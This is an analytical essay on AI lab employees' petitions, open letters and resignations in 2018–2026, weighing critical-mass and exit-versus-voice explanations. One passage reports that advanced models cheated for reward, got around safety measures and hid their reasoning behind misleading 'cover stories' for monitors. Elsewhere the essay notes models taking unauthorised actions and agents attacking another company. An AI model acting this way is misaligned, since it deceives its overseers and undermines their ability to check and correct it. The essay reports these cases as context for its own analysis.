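Nearly 2,700 Google employees, about 2% of Alphabet's staff, signed an open letter supporting Gebru, as did more than 4,000 people outside the company. They asked Google's research leaders to explain how they had rejected her paper and to commit to academic freedom. Pichai apologised for the way her departure had led some employees to question their place at Google, and the company later changed how it reviewed research papers and handled sensitive departures. Gebru's team asked for her return, but she did not come back. Two months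 after her departure, Google fired the team's other leader, Margaret Mitchell, saying she had moved confidential files outside the company.

The larger protest achieved more, as supporters of critical mass would expect. But its members asked Google to give up a small contract, while Gebru's supporters asked managers to admit that they had treated a colleague badly. Managers may find such an admission much harder to accept, however many people ask. Gebru's supporters were heard and probably helped change some procedures, but they didn't change the decision that had angered them.

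### The Pentagon letters of 2026

Early in 2026 the Pentagon wanted AI companies to allow "all lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to let it use Claude for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons. The Pentagon was also negotiating with Google and OpenAI, and in late February employees of those two companies published an open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided". They urged their leaders to refuse the same two uses, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*.

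The employees thought the letter would help because they believed the Pentagon was making each company fear that the others would give in. "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand", they wrote, as quoted in HCAMag's *Tech sector rallies against Pentagon demands for AI weapons use*. Kuran had made a similar argument about citizens who hide their dislike of a government, and the employees applied it to companies as well as individuals.

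The letter gained signatures quickly. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported more than 200 on 27 February. By the next day, 573 people from Google and 93 from OpenAI had signed, according to WrittenlyHub's *600+ Google and OpenAI Employees Just Signed a Joint Letter*. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits* later put the total at nearly a thousand. Granovetter's model would predict growth like this, but it would also occur if most employees first heard about the letter on the news. The 573 Google signatories were only about 0.3% of the roughly 190,000 people at Alphabet.

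OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours after Anthropic's talks collapsed, seemingly on terms Anthropic had rejected. OpenAI's employees had only a day or two to persuade anyone.

Google's employees had about two months to act. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind who writes online as turntrout, organised a petition to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, and more than 250 DeepMind employees signed it. Turner thought Dean was important enough to stop an unethical deal on his own by threatening to leave. Dean and more than 30 other employees of Google and OpenAI signed a court brief supporting Anthropic. Dean had left Google by August, though Turner acknowledges in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026) that nothing public connects Dean's departure with the Pentagon.

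Turner also worked out restrictions that Google could offer the Pentagon and sent them to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. In an essay for Transformer, Turner says that Hassabis passed the proposal to senior policy staff, relatively junior people gave it a first review, and the senior staff never replied. This is an example of the "voids" that the hospital nurses described, where nobody rejects an idea or deals with it.

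About 600 Google employees, including more than 20 principals, directors and vice presidents, wrote to chief executive Sundar Pichai asking him to refuse all classified military use of the company's AI, according to AI Productivity's *600 Google Employees, Including Senior Leaders, Demand Pentagon AI Block*. Google signed a Pentagon deal anyway. Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer, said the company had responded to workers' concerns by encouraging them to trust its leaders, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. She resigned in October, according to Biddle's *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (2026). Other DeepMind staff tried to form a union and talked of refusing to work on products such as Gemini, the company's AI assistant.

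Google's employees won in 2018 and lost in 2026. The share who signed had fallen from about 5% to 0.3%, which fits the critical-mass view. But refusing the Pentagon had also become much more dangerous for the company, so a petition with 10,000 signatures might have failed too. A second Fortune (2026) article reports that the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and ordered the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products within six months. OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had all accepted terms similar to Google's.

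Anthropic was the only one of these companies to refuse, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the refusal himself. That fits the view that decision authority matters most. But Amodei's staff may have made it harder for him to compromise later. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reported that Anthropic's researchers complicated the company's efforts to reach a deal with the Pentagon after the clash.

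### "Pacing the Frontier"

*Pacing the Frontier*, the largest public statement by frontier lab staff, appeared on 28 July 2026. It said that AI could greatly improve the future but that nothing guaranteed it would. According to the statement, the leading companies believed they might be close to automating AI research, and the technology could then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control it. The statement said people might need "the option to buy time" to deal with new risks, improve security and strengthen oversight. It added that competition discouraged every company and country from slowing down alone, and that the world lacked the means to coordinate a slowdown.

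They therefore made one request, asking the US government to back international work on new technical and governance tools that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The statement does not name any such tools, but one might be a way for rival countries to check how much computing power each is using to train AI.

Staff asked the government only for the ability to slow the pace of AI later, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. Readers could easily mistake this for a demand to slow down at once. ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reported that staff had urged the government to slow the pace of AI. People who wanted their company to stop training tomorrow could sign alongside colleagues who wanted it to race ahead until every rival agreed to stop.

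The statement had 1,134 signatories on the first day, 1,171 in a later version and more than 1,300 by early September. Nearly nine-tenths of them had signed by the day of publication, whereas the Pentagon letter collected most of its names in public. The organisers seem to have gathered names first and then revealed them together. In Granovetter's model, this is the remedy for a stalled letter.

Even so, the signatories probably fell short of the 25% at which Centola's naming game tipped. If all 1,300 had worked at Anthropic, they would have made up about a quarter of its 5,300 employees, but they came from at least five companies. The published totals aren't broken down by company.

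The statement was probably not dissent. Amodei, Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, all signed it, and both companies officially endorsed it. An engineer who signs a statement that her chief executive has signed and her company has endorsed is hardly objecting to what the company does.

Some signatories went further in personal comments. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted labs to start designing ways to coordinate before the government became involved. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world was "locked in a deadly race" and that going slower would buy "much-needed time". Gao was criticising what his own employer was doing, though the statement he had signed contained no such criticism.

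Because so many leaders signed, the number of signatures is also a poor guide to how many people would sign something their leaders opposed. Signing could even help an employee's career if their boss had already signed. But the statement may help dissenters later. An engineer who says in a meeting that development is moving too fast for the safety team can now point out that her own chief executive signed it, which makes it harder for colleagues to dismiss her as a doomer.

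*Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training that summer, partly in response to the growing concern, while they investigated models that had taken unauthorised actions. But nobody who signed had asked for a pause, and OpenAI's agents had just hacked another company, so the incidents explain the pause better than the concern does. OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra on 28 August, a month after its chief scientist and its chief research officer signed.

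### How OpenAI changed its politics

Curi's Axios article of 2 October 2026 makes the strongest claim for employees' influence. It describes a small group of elite researchers who challenged executives at OpenAI and other labs and shaped the labs' policies, and its first example is a political donation that never arrived.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna gave $25 million in 2025 to Leading the Future, a super PAC (an American campaign group that can raise unlimited sums). It backed candidates who favoured the AI industry and campaigned against some who wanted stricter regulation. The group expected another $25 million from the Brockmans in the first quarter of 2026. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI employees criticised the donations as an attempt by the company's leaders to block regulation, although Brockman said he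 had given the money in a personal capacity.

The second payment did not come in the first or second quarter. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) recounts that on 1 June OpenAI's chief strategy officer showed employees a draft blog post on the company's political position. In the published version, OpenAI said that no outside political group spoke for it. Ten days after publication, Brockman told staff on Slack that he had "no plans to donate more at this time" and felt terrible that the group had become "so much of a distraction for people here".

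That message is unusually good evidence that a concern was acted on, because Brockman, who made the decision, wrote to the people who had complained and mentioned the effect on them. He didn't say they had changed his mind about regulation, and he may also have been tired of bad publicity outside the company. Guardrails Alliance, a rival super PAC, credited pressure from both inside and outside. OpenAI staff said in July that they would give it more than $200,000, but that money can't explain Brockman's decision, because he had told them about the decision a month earlier.

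The decision was also easy to change, because the money was Brockman's, he needed nobody's permission, and keeping it didn't delay a product. Leading the Future still had $50 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Nobody has published the number of employees who complained, so we can't tell from this case whether changing his mind took a critical mass or a dozen people whom he respected.

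Curi also reports that researchers and other employees said they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. The company had recently backed an Illinois bill to make AI companies more transparent and, at the last minute, a California bill on independent audits. An OpenAI spokesperson agreed that there was "a lot of debate inside OpenAI" but said the company's positions depended on what it was seeing in its own technology and how fast it was advancing.

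OpenAI's explanation fits the order of events fairly well. In August, after the Hugging Face attack, the company asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The attack may have made employees' arguments for regulation more convincing, but it would also have made outright opposition embarrassing even if no employee had spoken up.

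Political pressure pushed the companies in the same direction. People close to them told Curi that executives had adapted as the public backlash grew, and now expected some regulation and wanted to shape it. OpenAI also negotiated over a California chatbot law named after a teenager who took his own life after consulting ChatGPT. Forlini (2026), in *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift*, treats the negotiation as part of the same change in strategy. Researchers who worry about self-improving AI might well support such a law, but they are unlikely to be the main reason for it.

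People in Washington also disagree about how much influence the researchers have. One source close to the administration told Curi that the researchers had "neutered" OpenAI, while a White House official called the company an incredible partner. Most likely, employees helped decide how quickly and how far OpenAI moved after the hack and the backlash had made some movement probable.

### Scarce people and large numbers

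Curi attributes the researchers' influence mainly to their scarcity. Labs compete for a few scientists whose pay can reach hundreds of millions of dollars, and an OpenAI investor said that AI chief executives must take safety seriously and accept regulation to keep them. That is a different kind of power from the one in the critical-mass view, as a simple model shows. Suppose executives give way when

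n · q · V > K,

where n is the number of people who object, q is how much more likely each becomes to leave if the company refuses, V is what it costs to replace one of them, and K is what it costs to give way. Twenty star researchers who would cost $200 million each to replace, and who each become 5 percentage points more likely to leave, put $200 million at risk. A thousand engineers who would cost $1 million each put only $50 million at risk.

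In this model, the number of employees matters, but the right 20 people can matter four times as much as 1,000 others. Either group could make it sensible to give up a $25 million donation, even if the company were paying for it. Neither group can justify delaying a major release if the delay costs $1 billion. That may be why staff influence is clearer in lobbying and political donations than in decisions about which models to train.

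Being hard to replace also does not always protect researchers. The day before Curi's article appeared, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers. *Pacing the Frontier* also warns that AI may soon automate AI research. If it does, labs will need human researchers less, and the researchers will lose much of their bargaining power when they most want to use it.

The table compares the main cases. The shares are of Alphabet's whole staff.

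| Case | Who took part | What they wanted | What followed | Rival explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, 2018 | About 4,000 at Google (5%) | Pichai to cancel a military contract | Google let it expire | The contract was small, and some staff resigned |
| Gebru letter, 2020 | Nearly 2,700 at Google (2%) | Research leaders to explain themselves and protect academic freedom | An apology and new procedures, but Gebru did not return | Bad publicity and thousands of outside supporters |
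| "We Will Not Be Divided", 2026 | Nearly 1,000 at Google and OpenAI (0.3% of Alphabet on 28 February) | Both companies to refuse two military uses | Both made deals with the Pentagon | Anthropic's punishment for refusing, and rivals willing to accept |
| Letter to Pichai, 2026 | About 600 at Google (0.3%) | Google to refuse classified military work | Google made a deal | The same pressures |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026 | More than 1,300 at several companies | The US government to support tools for slowing AI | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it | Their leaders already agreed |
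| Super PAC donations, 2026 | An unknown number at OpenAI | Brockman to stop funding the group | He made no second donation | Bad publicity outside the company |

The failed efforts involved the smallest known shares of employees, which slightly favours the critical-mass view. But they were also the cases in which conceding would have harmed the company most. Six cases are too few to tell these explanations apart, particularly when nobody has listed the petitions that never reached the press.

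Maven is evidence against a fixed threshold. If 5% of a company's staff can help end a contract, dissenters don't always need a quarter of their colleagues to sign. But more employees may have agreed than signed, and Google's managers may have had a good idea of how many.

### When the worried people are already a majority

Anthropic may be the hardest case to reconcile with the view that the number of dissenters determines whether dissent succeeds. In September, after his colleague Jacob Coxon resigned, Samuel Marks, who leads a team there that works on overseeing AI systems, responded in a personal capacity. He wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Joe Benton wrote *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) two weeks after leaving. He likewise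 described many former colleagues as "terrified" and said that fear of extinction was not a fringe view inside the labs.

If they are right, safety concern at Anthropic has the numbers, respected individuals and sympathetic decision makers that earlier dissenters lacked. Yet the company continues to build more powerful models, so neither critical mass nor decision authority seems to have been enough to stop it.

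Marks and Benton may have overstated how common the concern is. Both worked on safety, so they would have known more worried people than a salesperson would, and neither cited a survey. But the concern probably isn't confined to the safety team, since Anthropic's co-founders have expressed similar fears in public.

A better reply is that employees can worry without objecting. Marks said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. An employee can think there is a 10% chance of catastrophe and still support her company's plan if she thinks the chance would be higher without it.

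Suppose that everyone at a lab puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% if all labs race and 3% if all of them slow down, and cares only about reducing that risk. Whether they want their lab to slow down alone depends on how they think that would change the risk. If they expect the risk to fall to 9%, they should all want to slow down, whatever their rivals do. If they expect it to rise to 11%, because a more careless company would take the lead, they should all vote to carry on, however frightened they are.

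On that second assumption, every employee at the lab could be worried without any of them dissenting. Outsiders could then learn almost nothing about whether the company would slow down by counting worried employees. They would have to survey employees on what they want their own company to do if its rivals don't slow down too.

Competition could therefore limit both what even a unanimous staff would choose and what it could achieve. A majority at one lab can change that lab's behaviour, but the risk also depends on what other labs do. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* appealed to a government because their own executives could not grant what they wanted. Benton adds that companies that agreed to hold back could currently face antitrust liability, since American law restricts deals between competitors. Employees might need critical mass at several companies, followed by a change in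 the law.

The limit isn't absolute. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms while its rivals accepted them, and suffered consequences. OpenAI stopped training for two weeks and cancelled a finished model. Labs evidently have some freedom to do expensive things when their leaders think they are necessary. A majority inside a lab could use that freedom to get better monitoring, outside tests or a month's delay, even if it could not persuade the lab to leave the race.

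Competition is also a convenient excuse. In September both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion and OpenAI reportedly at more than $1 trillion. An executive who wanted that money would give employees the same reason for pressing on as one who sincerely feared a careless rival. Outsiders could tell them apart more easily if a law or an agreement held every lab back equally, because only the executive who feared a rival would welcome it.

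### Models that staff do not want to release

By November 2026, some of the disagreement had moved from the general pace of AI to particular models. Mills reported that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI had doubts about releasing their companies' strongest models. These doubts are closer to dissent than *Pacing the Frontier* was, because a lab can withhold a model without a government's help.

The employees had specific reasons for their doubts. Labs train models partly by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models are better at cheating to earn the reward, sometimes by getting around safety measures. Researchers used to catch this by reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts, but Mills's sources said the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the people checking it.

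Some insiders thought these problems were fixable. Others wanted the labs to keep future frontier models for internal use, and a third group wanted them to stop training new ones. So even if many employees are worried, any one proposal may lack broad support. If 60% of a lab's researchers were worried but split equally among these three positions, each position would have the support of only 20% of the researchers.

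OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility began in training. The spokesperson said Anthropic might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company, and cited the recent delay to pre-training. In the replies that Mills quotes, neither company denied that many of its employees had these doubts or credited those employees with the changes.

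Anthropic is right that an unreleased model can do harm, since unreleased models carried out the Hugging Face attack. But keeping the strongest models inside the lab would also hide them from outsiders. Benton argues that the public won't demand restraint while it can't see what the most advanced systems are doing. Employees who persuade a lab not to release a model could therefore lose some of the outside pressure that has made executives listen to them.

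Mills had many sources by the standards of a news report, but they can't show what share of several thousand employees agree with them. Some may also have worked outside the two companies. The employees she described feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and that Anthropic's and OpenAI's leaders had lost touch with the danger. That is hard to reconcile with Marks's claim that senior people worry most. He may have been thinking more of senior researchers, who see the test results, than of the executives who set launch dates.

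## Whether leaving weakens or strengthens dissent

Employees who can't persuade their executives to hold back a model can still resign. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways people can respond when a company, party or state gets worse. They can use exit, by buying from a competitor or giving up their membership, or voice, by trying to change it from within.

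Hirschman feared that exit could weaken voice, because the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave. When a state school declines, the parents who would have fought hardest for it may move their children to private schools, and the head teacher then hears only from parents who are easier to satisfy. Likewise, if a lab's most alarmed researchers resign, its leaders could hear fewer complaints about its testing while the testing gets worse.

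Yet Hirschman also thought that voice depends on the possibility of exit. Executives have less reason to listen to an employee who will stay regardless. A researcher whom a rival would hire can use the threat of leaving to win another month of testing, but she loses that influence once she leaves. Loyalty helps because loyal people put off leaving and complain first, which gives the organisation time to respond.

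Some organisations affect people even after they leave. A parent who moves her child to a private school still has to live among the people the state school educates. A researcher who quits a lab still lives in the same world as its models, which gives her a reason to stay and fight. This reasoning can also trap her, since the worse the lab behaves, the more dangerous it seems to leave it to others. Hirschman thought something similar helped explain why so few American officials resigned over the Vietnam War. Some of the doubters who stayed became recognised dissenters, whose objections colleagues could predict and discount. President Lyndon Johnson reportedly greeted one of them, his aide Bill Moyers, as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing".

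*When Does Voice Lead to Exit?* (McClean, Burris and Detert, 2013) compared restaurants and found that more speaking up by employees went with lower turnover where managers were willing and able to make changes, and with higher turnover where they weren't. If labs are similar, one that invites objections but never acts on them may lose more people than one that never invites them. A wave of resignations could then be a sign that speaking up had already failed. The comparison is loose, though, because few people quit a restaurant out of fear that it will harm the public.

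### The departures from OpenAI

The first exit had the largest consequences. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, recalls that Anthropic's founders quit OpenAI to form the company in 2021. They included Dario Amodei, OpenAI's former vice president of research, and his sister Daniela, who had run safety and policy there. Dario Amodei has denied the common inference that they left because of OpenAI's deal with Microsoft. He said it was unproductive to keep arguing with someone else's vision when he and people he trusted could pursue their own.

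The group that left OpenAI to found Anthropic gained the authority to make decisions for a frontier lab, which it had lacked at OpenAI. Anthropic's 2023 policy of tying safeguards to a model's abilities seems to have prompted OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write similar policies. But the founders also added a competitor to the race that worried them. When Ilya Sutskever started Safe Superintelligence in 2024, TIME counted it as at least the third company founded by insiders who believed they could build superintelligent AI more safely than their rivals. The magazine observed that the race had accelerated with each new entrant so far.

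Sutskever had led OpenAI's Superalignment team with Jan Leike. OpenAI set up the team in July 2023 to find ways to control AI much smarter than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Both men announced in May 2024 that they were leaving, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Sutskever made no such complaint and said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AI. Many people still inferred a quarrel over safety, because he had helped to fire Sam Altman.

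In August 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, estimated in Fortune that the number of staff there working on the long-term safety of very advanced AI had fallen that year from about 30 to about 16. He described people giving up one by one, not a coordinated walkout, though some may have left for ordinary reasons. The departures had one clear effect, since Kokotajlo helped end OpenAI's restrictive exit agreements by refusing to sign one. It is harder to find an effect on how OpenAI tested or released its models.

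### When half the worried people leave

Suppose a lab chooses ten people at random from its 1,000 senior staff for each release meeting, and 200 of them share a safety concern. Half of those 200 then resign, and the lab replaces them with people who don't have the concern.

| In a meeting of ten | Before the departures | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of worried people | 2 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one | 89% | 65% |
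| Chance of at least three | 32% | 7% |

The average number of worried people in the room halves, but the chance of having at least three falls by more than three-quarters. Departures weaken dissent much more if it requires several worried people in a meeting than if one is enough. Ordinary recruitment would reverse little of this effect. If a fifth of the new recruits shared the concern, as a fifth of the staff did before, the chance of having at least three would rise only from 7% to 11%.

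The effect also depends on who leaves. If the head of safety attends every meeting and shares the concern, the chance that a meeting includes at least one worried person stays at 100% after the other 99 resignations. If he resigns too and his successor doesn't share the concern, the chance drops to 61%. His departure alone can therefore reduce that chance more than the other 99 combined.

The table counts people who hold a concern, though many of them may never voice it. Suppose that only 100 of the 200 spoke up, and that they were the ones who left, as Hirschman would have feared. The remaining 100 still worry, but nobody raises objections in meetings anymore. If the resignations shocked all 100 into speaking, however, people would raise as many objections as before. The same departures could therefore end open dissent or leave it undiminished, depending on how the people who stay react.

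Hirschman wrote in 1993 that leaving had both weakened and strengthened dissent in East Germany. For decades, the opposition at home weakened as discontented people left for West Germany. In 1989, so many people left at once through Hungary that others who meant to stay protested in the streets. Those departures were sudden and visible to everyone, unlike those of researchers who leave a lab one by one.

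### The resignations of 2026

*AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that researchers publicly left both OpenAI and Anthropic within a week in February 2026. One was Mrinank Sharma, who had led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team since early 2025 and had worked on defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism. In his letter of 9 February, he warned of a world "in peril" from AI and from other, interconnected crises. Landymore, writing for Futurism, found the letter "painfully devoid of specifics", although Sharma hinted at tension inside the company. According to NE Herald's *'World in peril'*, many commentators suggested that he left because of compromises on safety.

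The other was Zoë Hitzig of OpenAI. *AI Researchers Resign From Anthropic and OpenAI Citing Safety Concerns* grouped her departure with Sharma's. Her main public objection, in the New York Times, was to advertisements in ChatGPT. She feared they would give OpenAI a reason to exploit what users had confided in the chatbot, a more ordinary danger than the loss of control over AI. Neither company is known to have changed a decision because of these resignations. Even a sympathetic executive would have found Sharma's letter hard to act on, because it didn't identify a decision that Sharma wanted changed.

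Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August to join METR, the non-profit evaluator. He wrote that competition pushes every frontier company to invest too little in safety, and that outsiders need to see what is happening inside the labs. He didn't accuse Anthropic of being worse than its rivals, but he thought it was partly luck that the company had not had an incident as severe as the attack on Hugging Face. His departure left the lab with one fewer worried employee and cost him some access, but he can still try to influence labs from an organisation that inspects them.

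David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, announced in early October that he had quit. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the essay Robinson wrote for The Atlantic. Robinson argued that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", which no longer works now that AI is so capable. He praised his former colleagues but said the company was not taking enough care as it rushed from one launch to the next. He wanted layers of backup and slow planning, as in a nuclear plant, so that one person's mistake could not cause a disaster.

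OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models. These measures are close to what Robinson asked for, but after the Hugging Face attack the company had reason to take all of them whether or not he left.

### Jacob Coxon

The resignation that attracted the most attention came from someone much less senior. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, joined OpenAI in 2023 and worked on GPT-4o before moving to Anthropic. He worked on pre-training, not safety, and had been at Anthropic for only four months when he announced on X that he was leaving.

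He did so on Tuesday, 8 September 2026. Nolan gave the day as Monday, but another Fortune article (2026) dated the post to 8 September, and the Associated Press also reported that it appeared on Tuesday. Harici, a Turkish news site, shows the post dated 9 September, probably because of the time difference, since The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that the posts came late on Tuesday.

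Coxon wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly and that both were racing towards AI that could improve itself. He thought that OpenAI's staff had not grasped how much was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted no rival to be as careful. According to *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, The Bhutanese's reprint of his TIME interview, he left because he had concluded that progress was speeding up and that nobody had it under control, not because of any single breakthrough.

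In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but feared that the pressure to race would eventually make it skip steps in its oversight. eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits* quotes him calling Anthropic "far and away the most responsible player" compared with OpenAI. He was therefore protesting the race, not a particular model or decision, so it is hard to say what Anthropic could have done to satisfy him, short of dropping out.

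Coxon's post had more than 90 million views within a day and over 150 million by 10 September. Other people had resigned with much the same message, and Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, asked why this one spread so much further. Coxon was probably easier to believe because he had no financial reason to exaggerate what Anthropic's technology could do. Anthropic's staff must stay six months before they own any of their shares, and he left two months before that point. He did still own shares in OpenAI.

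Preparation also helped. Gizmodo noted that Coxon gave the Wall Street Journal an exclusive before he posted, so a major newspaper was ready with the story. An employee who quit on impulse might say the same things to only a few hundred followers.

That summer's incidents with rogue AI agents had also made people more willing to listen. Two days before Coxon's post, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that racing forward at all costs seemed "absurd once one internalizes the seriousness of the stakes", as Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported. Because some company leaders were already arguing for restraint, it is hard to credit Coxon with what the companies did later that month.

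### Whether one exit revealed a hidden mass

The most unusual thing about Coxon's resignation was the response from people who stayed at Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, the company's alignment science lead, replied publicly that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" and put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, also highlighted Hubinger's admission that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, which means making sure that an AI much smarter than people does what they intend.

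Hubinger agreed with Coxon about the danger and the lack of a plan, but he thought Anthropic was trying its best, and he didn't resign. Open Magazine's *‘AI could kill us all’* (2026) adds that the 10% figure was Hubinger's personal estimate and that he considered current models low-risk. Samuel Marks, who also replied to Coxon, didn't call for anyone to leave.

Kuran's account of hidden opinions may explain these replies. If many employees had kept their fears to themselves, one colleague's exit could have shown them that it was safe to speak. Benton said Coxon's resignation made him want to explain his own departure sooner than he had planned, and Jasmine Wang of OpenAI also responded with a public warning. Within a few days of the resignation, at least four people who worked on safety had said more than they otherwise might have.

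Four people are too few to be a mass, though, and their fears were already known. More than 1,300 lab employees had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, and in 2023 the heads of the three largest Western labs had called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Coxon seems to have revealed how bluntly senior safety staff would talk once someone else had started, rather than how many people were worried. Many engineers speaking publicly about the subject for the first time that week would be better evidence of a hidden mass, but nobody appears to have counted how many did.

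The resignation also isn't known to have led to any decision about a model. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra less than three weeks later, but the company's head of safety systems attributed that to failed evaluations, and Coxon no longer worked there. His effect on public debate is much clearer than his effect on either company.

Anthropic's dissenters lost little when he left, because he was a newcomer outside the safety team and may have had almost no say over releases. If Hubinger had left instead, the newspapers would have had a more senior source, but the company would have lost someone who manages safety research and talks to its leaders. Leaving seems to help dissent most when the person who leaves has little influence inside the company but outsiders will listen to her.

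Scholars of resistance to governments describe a similar division of labour. Just Security's *When Loyalties Shift* distinguishes "breaking" with an institution from "binding" within it, in which those who stay try to persuade colleagues. People who leave can draw attention and raise the pressure, while those who stay can organise and gather information. Its examples include Ron Conway, an investor who resigned from the board of Salesforce's charity after the company's chief executive called for troops in San Francisco. Current and former staff also criticised the chief executive, who apologised and withdrew the remark. As with Coxon and Hubinger, the resignation and the criticism from people who stayed probably worked better together than either would have alone.

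### The call to leave and the case for staying

In an open letter on 8 October 2026, Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, asked researchers who put safety first to leave frontier AI companies (Bengio, 2026). He admits that he dismissed warnings about his own field for years because he needed to believe his work was harmless to continue it, and he thinks people at the labs may be doing the same.

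Bengio mainly argues that safety work inside a lab does not slow the race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicts with the company's main goal of making the next model easier to ship. A better filter might prevent some harm, but it might also let the company release a model it would otherwise have held back. He doesn't accept that an American lab must win because China or a less careful rival would be worse, since he thinks none of them is ready to build such AI safely. He also doesn't expect governments to act in time.

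He also quotes Coxon's description of colleagues who had come to accept the race as inevitable. They concentrated on making their own work as safe as possible, even if they thought everything might spiral out of control. If Coxon is right, many who stay do not voice dissent, so their departure would weaken it less than their number suggests.

Bengio has a stake in researchers taking his advice, because he founded LawZero, a non-profit that wants to hire them. But LawZero also makes his advice more practical, because Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work, so a researcher who left could continue safety research elsewhere.

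Bengio grants that there are real reasons to stay, above all that insiders have far more information and resources than the public. Safety researchers at a lab can study its strongest models before anyone else, with computing power that few non-profits can afford. They can object before a release, whereas an outsider may not learn about the model until launch day. They can also tell executives things that confidentiality would prevent them from telling anyone else.

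Dissenters who leave may also have worse successors. *Why loyalty shifts are key to defeating autocrats* (Waging Nonviolence, 2026) warns that officials who resign in protest may be replaced by people more willing to obey. Benton found the same fear among safety staff at AI companies, who expected less conscientious people to replace them if they stopped. The fear is reasonable for someone who approves releases. It is less persuasive for one of 200 engineers who make training faster, because the company may not find anyone as good, and an engineer who thinks the work is dangerous would prefer a slower or less skilled replacement.

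A simple model shows what the two sides disagree about. Let v be the good an employee does each month inside the lab, w the good she could do each month elsewhere, and E the one-off effect of resigning in public. She can resign only once but can choose when. If E stays the same, she should stay as long as v is greater than w, because she can resign later. She should resign now only if waiting another month would reduce E by more than v − w.

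Suppose v is 3, w is 1 and E is 12. If E falls to 11 next month, she gains 2 (v minus w) by staying another month and loses 1 (the fall in E), so she should stay. If E falls to 9, she loses 3 and should leave now. Bengio in effect argues that v is small or even negative, so the calculation favours leaving whatever happens to E. People who stay usually think v is large, but their high pay and daily contact with colleagues who also stayed may bias that estimate. They would be sensible to write down in advance what would make them leave, and to show it to a friend outside the company.

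It isn't obvious whether E falls over time. Journalists could tire of resignations, and researchers will become less newsworthy if AI takes over their work. But Coxon's resignation came after several similar ones and received more attention than any of them.

### Staying but refusing

Around the time Coxon left, a contributor to an AI safety forum proposed a third course, in which employees would stay at the lab, openly refuse to do harmful work and let the company decide whether to fire them. If the company was doing harm in general, they would refuse all work until it stopped its training runs. The proposal assumes that executives would hesitate to dismiss a respected colleague for acting on her conscience, because the rest of the team would be watching. They might negotiate with her instead. By staying, she would also keep a less scrupulous person out of her job.

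Several people replied that a lab would not need to fire her right away. It could pay her to do unimportant work and wait until she made a mistake that gave it a respectable reason to dismiss her. She would then lose both her influence and the chance to choose when she left. The dispute over OpenAI's October dismissals shows how hard it can be for outsiders to tell whether the stated reason for a dismissal is a pretext.

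Outsiders can also verify a resignation much more easily than a refusal. They may not know which tasks a researcher who stays has turned down, and they could suspect her of taking a large salary for doing nothing. And it isn't always clear which tasks are harmful. Refusing to speed up training is fairly clear-cut, but work on making a model follow instructions may make it both safer and easier to sell.

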